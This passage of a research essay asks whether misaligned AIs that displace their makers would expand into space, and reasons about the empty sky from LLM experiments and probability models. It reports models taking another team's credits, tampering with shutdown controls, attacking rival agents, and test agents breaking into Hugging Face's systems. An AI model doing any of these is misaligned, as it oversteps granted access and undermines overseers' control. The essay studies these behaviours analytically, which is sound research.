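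We can compare these figures with what each kind of utility function would imply for the same gamble, if the payoff were everything the agent had.

| Utility of resources x | Chance of success needed to risk half a star for 100 billion | Reduction accepted for certainty | Nearest models at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x | 1 in 200 billion | 0% | Qwen3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Logarithm of x | 2.7% | 13.4% | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
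| −1/x | 50% | 25% | Claude Sonnet 5 |

In the standard family of curves that includes these three, an agent's utility function has a ceiling if and only if the agent accepts a reduction of more than 13.4%. Several of the newest models are near or past that threshold, which is the one that matters most for expansion.

This comparison is only suggestive. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate dislike of risk from the declining value of each extra dollar, and either could explain the caution. The pattern may also come from human writing, since people become more cautious at high stakes too. And the curve, which was measured only up to $10 million, may not keep the same shape when the stakes are as large as a galaxy.

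The wording of a task can also determine whether a model treats more of something as better. In some realistic scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, adding a sentence that told the models to maximise some quantity accounted for most of the variation in their choices. But when a scenario stated that a poor result would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, the models kept to the same cautious rule however the researchers phrased the task.

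Newer models also seem more consistent in how they value larger quantities. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment in which models voted on a tax to benefit a watershed, the land that drains into a river. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra always valued a whole region at least as highly as the local watershed inside it, while two older models valued the region less in five of eight comparisons. There was still a limit to what the newer models would pay for more, and they almost always voted no at $3,000 a year.

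Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested more directly whether models stop once they have enough. They gave language models long tasks in which some quantity had a target level and too much was as undesirable as too little, or in which several aims had to stay in balance. The models often did well at first but sometimes began increasing one quantity without limit, even though their rewards indicated that this was a mistake. The cause may have been a lapse of attention in a long task rather than a desire for more. Even so, an AI might pursue a limited goal as if it had no limit.

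A cap on reward can produce the opposite failure. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) were small reinforcement-learning systems, not language models. Part of their reward came from relieving simulated needs, up to a fixed total. They learned to keep those needs satisfied and left the task unfinished, although finishing it would have earned more reward. Such a system would count as expansionist only under the broad rule.

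### How far ahead

The only evidence about time comes from choices involving delays of one month to five years. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum, up to $30,000, later. They used the answers to work out how much less the models valued money as the delay grew. The choices of larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve best, as people's choices tend to.

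The shape of the discount curve matters a great deal over long periods. Suppose a reward five years away is worth half as much as an immediate one. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward t years away is worth 1/(1 + t/5) of its immediate value, while on an exponential curve the value halves with every five years of delay.

| Delay | Value on the hyperbolic curve | Value on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
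| 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| 40 years | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 200,000 | about 10^−60,206 |

A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest stars in roughly forty years and could cross the Galaxy in a million. Under the hyperbolic curve, an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would value 100 billion stars in a million years as much as 500,000 stars today, while under the exponential curve it would value them less than a single atom today.

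Hyperbolic discounting also leads to procrastination. Suppose launching a probe has a cost and brings a benefit three times as large 40 years later. If the launch is 1,000 years away, the AI discounts the cost and the benefit almost equally, so it plans to go ahead. When the time comes, the discounted benefit is only a third of the cost, so the AI puts off the launch. It could keep putting it off forever, unless the benefit were more than nine times the cost.

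Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. That is plausible for the next five years, but their data can't show how much weight the models place on later years. They also left out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. And a preference for money now over money later may be weak evidence of when a model would want anything else, because people can invest money and models have read a great deal about interest rates.

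### Resources and survival as means

An AI with a limited goal might still expand to protect that goal from threats, so it also matters whether models seek survival and resources as a means to other things. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven realistic office tasks. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The model could request more money through the official procedure or take credits from another team without permission. In another, the model could tamper with the controls to prevent the computer it was working on from being shut down.

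Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The rate rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Among versions that permitted the shortcut, models used it less often when it did not help with the task, which suggests that they used it partly because it was useful.

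This supports the idea that models sometimes seek resources because their task requires them, but it doesn't show that they seek as much as they can get. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. The tasks were short and had no lasting consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

More dramatic results tend to depend on the setting. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which two agents were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. The other four models in the comparison never attacked. All the reported attack rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials of each kind.

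*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two better-known studies of self-preservation and calls the evidence weakly positive. One tested whether 16 models would resist being shut down, but in its scenarios a model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. Neither study tested whether models gather resources or take precautions long in advance, as expansion for insurance would involve.

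Stated preferences about power suggest something similar. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and found that larger models tend to dislike power gained by force but moderately prefer other kinds. The distinction matters for space because taking a barren star requires no force against anyone. The models also moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs like themselves were copied, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a preference for self-copying probes.

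But a model that likes power won't necessarily take risks to get it. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine how many extra processors they received, some became more cautious with their tokens, and none became much bolder.

An AI with a narrow aim can still act on a much wider scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored. This makes it harder to assume that an AI with a local goal will act only locally. However, the agents had something to gain from the systems they entered, and an AI with a local goal may have nothing to gain from another star.

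### The gap between these studies and an expansion share

Most of these experiments measure models' stated preferences, not their final goals. Zhou and Ackerman found that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. Even the studies of actions mostly show how a model carries out a task that someone else set.

Present systems can't act at interstellar scale, so nobody can observe whether they would. Researchers could ask a model whether it would settle the Galaxy, but the answer might only reflect the science fiction in its training data.

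No study estimates an expansion share, and none of the percentages above can be used as one. The 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices*, for example, is the rate at which ten models broke rules or used other shortcuts in seven office tasks. Different tasks would have given a different rate, and even a model that took every shortcut might have had goals that expanding into space would not help it achieve.

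## What the empty sky implies under each measure

Even a reliable expansion share for the AIs we build on Earth would describe the products of only one civilisation. The empty sky is evidence about AIs that other civilisations built, if there were any, so it matters how much those AIs would have in common with ours. (Calculations in this section are original unless they come from a named source.)

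### From Earth to other civilisations

Some findings about present AI systems probably apply only to Earth. Language models that go wrong can resemble villains from human stories, and larger models discount future money much as people do, presumably because they learned both patterns from human writing. Other civilisations would have different writing, and some might not train AIs on text but instead evolve programs in simulated worlds, copy their own brains or write an AI's goals by hand.

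Other features should be more general. If a civilisation trains an AI at home, the training cannot directly reward or penalise anything the AI does at other stars. In any civilisation, AIs with very narrow goals will rarely displace their makers, so they should be uncommon among misaligned AIs. We can't work out s from these features, but they might make it similar across civilisations.

That similarity would greatly affect the chance of silence. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each lose control to a misaligned AI, and two methods of building AI. The "homebound" method never produces an expansionist AI, while the "mixed" method does so half the time. If 900 civilisations use the homebound method and 100 use the mixed one, we should expect 50 expansionist AIs, and the chance of silence is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. But if every civilisation uses the same method, and there is a 90% chance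 that it is the homebound one, the chance of silence is 90%. In both cases, a randomly chosen AI has a 5% chance of being expansionist.

Civilisations might also fall into a few families, each with its own way of building AI. Suppose that all the AIs in a family share the same attitude to expansion, and that each family independently has a 50% chance of being expansionist. The chance of silence is then 50% with one family, 12.5% with three, and about one in a million with twenty. As long as every family has members near enough for us to see, this chance depends on the number of families, not on M or the number of AIs in each family.

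### Machines without natural selection

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest a reason why machines everywhere might stay at home. They expect intelligence like ours to last a few thousand years at most before machines take over and survive for perhaps billions of years. They argue that natural selection rewarded survival of the fittest but will not be involved in the evolution of machines, which therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and may lead quiet, contemplative lives. If so, the empty sky need not be more puzzling just because machines would have so long to spread.

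"Need not" is too weak to explain the silence if there have been many such civilisations, because practically all of them would have to stay at home. Rees and Livio also think that we won't be able to understand these machines' motives, which makes it hard to be confident that none of them wants to expand into space. An AI without an evolved urge to spread might still do so because its goal uses a great deal of matter, or because it wants backups in case of a disaster at home.

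A reply posted online argues that machines would still be subject to natural selection. Evolution needs only variation, inheritance, and some variants being more successful than others. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this could begin in mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which carries its own blueprint. If a random disturbance alters the blueprint, the machine's copies inherit the change. The online reply adds that an AI spread across a galaxy could not keep its copies identical, because messages between distant regions would take tens of thousands of years and each copy would have to adapt to local materials and energy sources.

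Selection among copies changes which goals are common later, whatever measure we start with. If one copy in a million has a goal that leads it to make 1% more copies per generation than the rest, its descendants will be in the majority after about 1,390 generations. If it starts as one in a billion, this takes about 2,080 generations. So a goal with a thousandth of the initial weight takes only 50% longer to reach a majority. At a thousand years per generation, both periods are very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

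Mutant probes might also attack the originals, which some people have proposed as a reason we see no probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, modelled the conflict with predator-prey equations from biology. In their model, the mutants drove the originals to extinction and then spread through the Galaxy in their place. Mutation therefore reduced the total number of probes even less than earlier work had suggested.

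Engineers could try to prevent mutation. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build self-copying probes, because a mutation might lead them to destroy their makers or to multiply without limit. They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had already conceded the danger but thought designers could make any faulty copy fail as soon as it was built. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) suggests that a simple checksum might be enough, a number calculated from the blueprint that a new machine could recalculate before it starts working.

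A 64-bit checksum would miss a random error only about once in 2 × 10^19 cases. If 100 billion probes replaced themselves every thousand years for ten billion years, they would make 10^18 copies. Even if every copy contained an error, the chance that the checksum missed any of them would be only about 5%, and a longer checksum would make that chance negligible. So Tipler seems to be right about copying errors. But a checksum would not stop an AI from redesigning itself on purpose, or keep its goals from shifting as it learned about new surroundings. A probe intelligent enough to build an industry at an unfamiliar star would be especially prone to such changes.

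Selection also needs a population of copies to act on, and an AI that stays at home as a single system doesn't provide one. The online reply accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to stay at home. An AI that wants its goal to last, and expects distant copies to drift away from that goal, may therefore decide not to make any. Selection can make a lineage more expansionist once it has started to expand, but it does not by itself explain the first launch.

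However, the population could exist at home. An AI might run as millions of copies that compete for energy on one planet, and a variant that left would have new resources to itself. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. One reader of the online reply objected that evolved creatures repeat behaviours that worked in the past, which have never included flying to the stars. This objection makes an early departure less likely, but it applies less to machines that already operate in space.

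Suppose one stay-at-home AI in a thousand eventually gives rise to a variant that leaves. Then s, measured over the AIs' whole lifetimes, is at least about 0.1%, even if it was zero when they displaced their makers. A million misaligned AIs would produce about a thousand expansions. For misaligned AIs to be the Great Filter, practically all of them would have to start with modest goals and prevent such changes for as long as they lasted.

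Some expansions would fail. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that probes would face threats to their survival, as biological species do, so most would not spread very far, and we might not have seen any even if someone is building them. It allows that some might still spread widely through a galaxy. If only 1% of expansionist AIs succeed, the expected number of expansions falls by a factor of 100. This could explain the empty sky if we would otherwise expect 50 expansions, but not if we would expect 500,000.

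### Prestige, backups and quiet probes

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed another reason for restraint in May 2026, which Sergey Ivliev reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov expects civilisations to become so complex that they delegate more and more of their major decisions to AI. If the motives for settling the Galaxy are mainly prestige and romance, a rational AI may see little point in it.

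This could well be true of an AI that advises a civilisation, but the main arguments for a high expansion share don't depend on prestige. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for distant stars even if nobody admires it for taking them. An AI that wants to protect one building may also want backups for reasons unrelated to prestige.

Ivliev accepts what Popov says about prestige but rejects the conclusion that rational AIs would not expand at all. He argues that what is rational depends on one's goals, and lists six reasons for sending probes. Three of them, preserving knowledge, preserving life and observing other planets, might not matter to a misaligned AI. The other three, protection against disasters at home, spare computing capacity and keeping options open, could help an AI pursue almost any lasting goal.

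He puts the case for backups as an inequality:

pV > c

Here V is the value a civilisation places on its survival and its heritage, p is the probability per billion years of a disaster that would destroy it if it had no backups, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use. Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules. About nine hours of sunlight on one square kilometre near the Earth would supply that much. A civilisation using 10^16 watts, at the low end of his range for one that commands the energy of a whole planet, would use it in five thousandths of a second. Building the probe and slowing it down would take more energy, but c would still be tiny.

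The inequality assumes that backups remove the whole risk and create no new one. If they remove only a fraction r of it, and add a probability q of disaster, for instance because copies return as rivals, the condition becomes

(pr − q)V > c

Since c is so small, nearly everything depends on whether pr is larger than q. Under the broad rule, s therefore depends heavily on how well AIs can control distant copies of themselves. This is partly an engineering question, and it may have the same answer everywhere. If no design can keep a copy loyal for a million years, AIs with very different bounded goals could all stay home for the same reason.

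Ivliev thinks it is a strong assumption that every advanced civilisation would refuse to send probes, because civilisations may not share values and a single old one could reach a large region. But he expects the probes to be quiet. They would be small, hibernate for long periods, use little energy and copy themselves only under strict limits, since a careful AI would regard uncontrolled copying as dangerous. He estimates that launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

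Probes like these would leave the sky looking empty, because they would not use the stars on a large scale. An AI insuring itself against an accident at home may need only a few dormant archives, whereas one defending itself against rivals could need industry around many stars, which would be more visible. An AI that is expansionist under the narrow rule seems to have less reason to stay quiet for long, since every star it left alone would be a resource it could have used. The share of misaligned AIs that expand visibly is therefore probably lower than s under the broad rule, and may be close to s under the narrow one.

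Ivliev argues that the absence of quiet probes is also evidence, because any old civilisation able to send them should have left something in or near the Solar System. He also says that searches for such probes are underdeveloped and that a small, inactive one could be very hard to detect. If our searches so far had a 1% chance of finding each probe, independently of the others, the chance of missing a thousand of them would be about one in 23,000. But the probes may all be small and dormant, in which case we would probably miss them all for the same reason, and the chance of finding nothing could be close to 99% however many there were.

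### The measures compared

The table gives the expansion share under each measure and the chance of silence, exp(−Ms), for three misaligned AIs and for a million. It assumes that their goals are independent and that we would notice any expansion, so it is least reliable for AIs that expand only as insurance. In the row for simplicity weighting, k is the length in bits of the shortest description of some expansionist goal.

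| Measure | Rule | Expansion share s | Chance of silence, M = 3 | Chance of silence, M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting over final states | Both | Practically 100% | 5% | About 10^−434,000 |
| Equal counting over observations | Narrow | Practically 0 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| Equal counting over observations | Broad | Near 0 or near 100% | Near 100% or 5% | Near 100% or near 0 |
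| Equal counting over action histories | Both | Practically 0 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| Simplicity weighting | Both | At least 2^−k, but otherwise no figure | 5% to 100% | At most 39% if k = 20 |
| Training distribution | Both | No figure | 5% to 100% | 0 to 100% |

Equal counting over final states supports the claim about nearly all goals only if leaving home carries practically no risk. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible outcomes at home, a 1% risk of a worthless result reduced s to about one in 23,000. We would still expect about 43 of a million AIs to expand, so it would be extremely unlikely that none did. With 2,000 outcomes at home and the same risk, s is about two in a billion, and the chance that none of a million AIs expands is 99.8%. The measure does not determine how many outcomes to allow at home.

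Counting over observations gives an all-or-nothing result under the broad rule. AIs that want to see certain images would expand only to protect their cameras and screens, and whether that is worthwhile hardly depends on which images they want. If they face similar dangers and have similar technology, nearly all of them should make the same choice.

Counting goals over action histories makes silence practically certain, but only for AIs that act almost at random and would hardly ever displace their makers. If these AIs instead faced a single choice between launching a probe and staying home for good, half would launch, and silence from a million of them would be practically impossible.

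Under simplicity weighting, any single figure for s would depend mainly on the language chosen, so the table gives only the lower limit. The 39% figure assumes that some expansionist goal has a 20-bit description. If the shortest description of such a goal takes 38 bits, as "maximise hydrogen" did in a language that assigns a number to each English word, the limit rules out almost nothing.

The training distribution is the most relevant measure for AIs that developers train, but we have no number for it. Nobody has observed which goals training gives to AIs able to displace their makers, let alone how those goals extend to other stars.

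The empty sky is compatible with every row if there have been only three misaligned AIs, but if there have been a million, it is compatible only with measures under which s is at most a few in a million.

### When we are unsure of the measure

Few people would be certain which of these measures is correct. Someone might give 90% credence to a measure on which 99% of misaligned AIs are expansionist, and 10% to one on which practically none are. It would be a mistake to average the two shares and put the result, an s of about 89%, into the formula. For a million AIs, that would make the chance of silence about 10^−387,000.

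That is the wrong calculation. If we are unsure which measure applies to all the AIs, we should work out the chance of silence under each and then average the results:

0.9 × (practically 0) + 0.1 × (practically 1) = about 10%

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found the same mistake in the usual treatment of the Drake equation, which uses a single best guess in place of an uncertain quantity. The average share would be the right one to use if each civilisation's AI were drawn separately, with 90% coming from one distribution and 10% from the other, but not if the same unknown distribution applies to them all.

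The 10% also barely depends on M, whether there are ten thousand AIs or a billion, provided that s on the low measure is far below 1/M. With a million AIs, for example, the chance of silence falls from 10% to 3.7% if the low measure implies an s of one in a million, and to about one in 220,000 if it implies an s of one in 100,000.

This limits how much the silence can count against AI as the filter. Suppose that before looking at the sky, we thought it equally likely that there had been a million misaligned AIs within view and that there had been none. Silence is certain if there were none and has a 10% chance if there were a million. After taking it into account, the probability of a million is

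0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

The visibility objection therefore lowers the probability that the AIs existed and stayed at home from 50% to about 9%. Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation in our part of the Galaxy ever ran industry in space with AI, because this explanation doesn't require every such civilisation to show restraint. On these assumptions, that kind of reasoning is good but far from conclusive.

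The 9% may be too high because the number of misaligned AIs, M, depends on their goals. If training mostly produces narrow, local goals, s may be low, but M will also be low because few AIs will have a reason to displace their makers. For a million misaligned AIs to have stayed on their home planets, their goals would have to be broad enough to motivate taking over a planet but too narrow to motivate expanding beyond it. If the credence in a very low s, given a million misaligned AIs, is 4% rather than 10%, the probability of a million after silence is about 4%.

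Some people may prefer not to choose between a few measures and simply say that s could be anything. If they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance of silence is the average of exp(−Ms) over that range:

∫ exp(−Ms) ds from 0 to 1 = (1 − e^(−M)) ÷ M

The chance of silence is 32% if M is 3. For large M it is almost exactly 1/M, so one in a thousand for a thousand AIs and one in a million for a million. If we were sure that s was 50%, the chance after a million AIs would be far lower, about 10^−217,000. But for large M the chance is still far below 10%, because spreading belief evenly over s puts very little of it on values close to zero.

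An even spread is itself a choice of measure, over expansion shares instead of goals. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of s, we could spread our belief evenly over its logarithm, from one in a trillion (10^−12) to 1. The chance of silence after a million AIs is then about 48%, but this depends on where the range begins. Starting it at 10^−24 raises the chance to about 74%.

| Belief about s | Chance of silence, M = 1,000,000 | Probability of a million AIs after silence, if it was 50% before |
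|---|---|---|
| Certainly 99% | About 10^−430,000 | Practically 0 |
| 90% credence in 99%, 10% in practically 0 | 10% | 9% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Evenly spread over the logarithm, from 10^−12 to 1 | 48% | 32% |

The last three rows all describe someone who is unsure about s, but they give different probabilities to values below about one in a million. How the rest of the probability is spread above that level has little effect on the result. So when M is this large, a good argument against extremely low values would affect the visibility objection a great deal, while an argument that s is 99% rather than 50% would hardly affect it.

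### From silence back to the measures

We can also reason from the empty sky to the goals of misaligned AIs. If we knew that a million of these AIs had existed, the empty sky would almost rule out any measure on which 1% or more of them are expansionist. Someone who had only 10% credence in a measure on which practically none are expansionist would have to become almost certain of it.

But we do not know that there have been a million misaligned AIs, and the silence is easier to explain if there have been none. The next table starts with 10% credence in the low measure and 90% in the high one. It assumes that there have been either a million or none, and that which measure is correct doesn't depend on the number.

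| Probability of a million AIs before looking at the sky | Credence in the low measure after silence | Probability of a million AIs after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 99% | 92% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

If p is the probability we assign, before looking at the sky, to a million misaligned AIs having existed, then finding the sky empty multiplies the odds in favour of the low measure by 1/(1 − p). When p is 50%, those odds double from 1:9 to 2:9. They would change greatly only if we were already nearly sure, from evidence other than the sky, that misaligned AIs had been common.

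There are few such reasons. On Sandberg and colleagues' figures, there is a good chance that the Galaxy never contained another civilisation, so its silence can favour one value of s over another by a factor of at most about 2.7. That would raise the credence in the low measure from 10% to at most 23%. Finding that life had begun independently on several nearby planets would strengthen the inference by making other civilisations more likely. It would not be enough by itself, because M also depends on how often civilisations survive long enough to build AI and then lose control of it. Evidence that alignment is very difficult would make that loss of control more likely.

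The self-indication assumption leads to a different result, because it gives extra weight to worlds with more civilisations like ours. If we began by thinking that one misaligned AI and a million were equally likely, the assumption would make a million AIs a million times as likely as one. After we observed silence, our credence in the low measure would rise from 10% to more than 99.999%. Anyone who wants to infer AIs' goals from the empty sky has to take a position on this assumption first.

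Even a strong inference of this kind would not show which measure is correct. Counting over action histories and a training process that gives every AI local goals both make silence practically certain, so observing silence doesn't change their relative odds. Silence also doesn't distinguish AIs that have no use for the stars from AIs that would like to use them but cannot trust their own copies. What we infer about other civilisations' AIs applies to ours only if they acquire their goals in similar ways. If every other civilisation evolved its AIs in simulated worlds, a million AIs that stayed at home would be weak evidence about an AI trained on human text.
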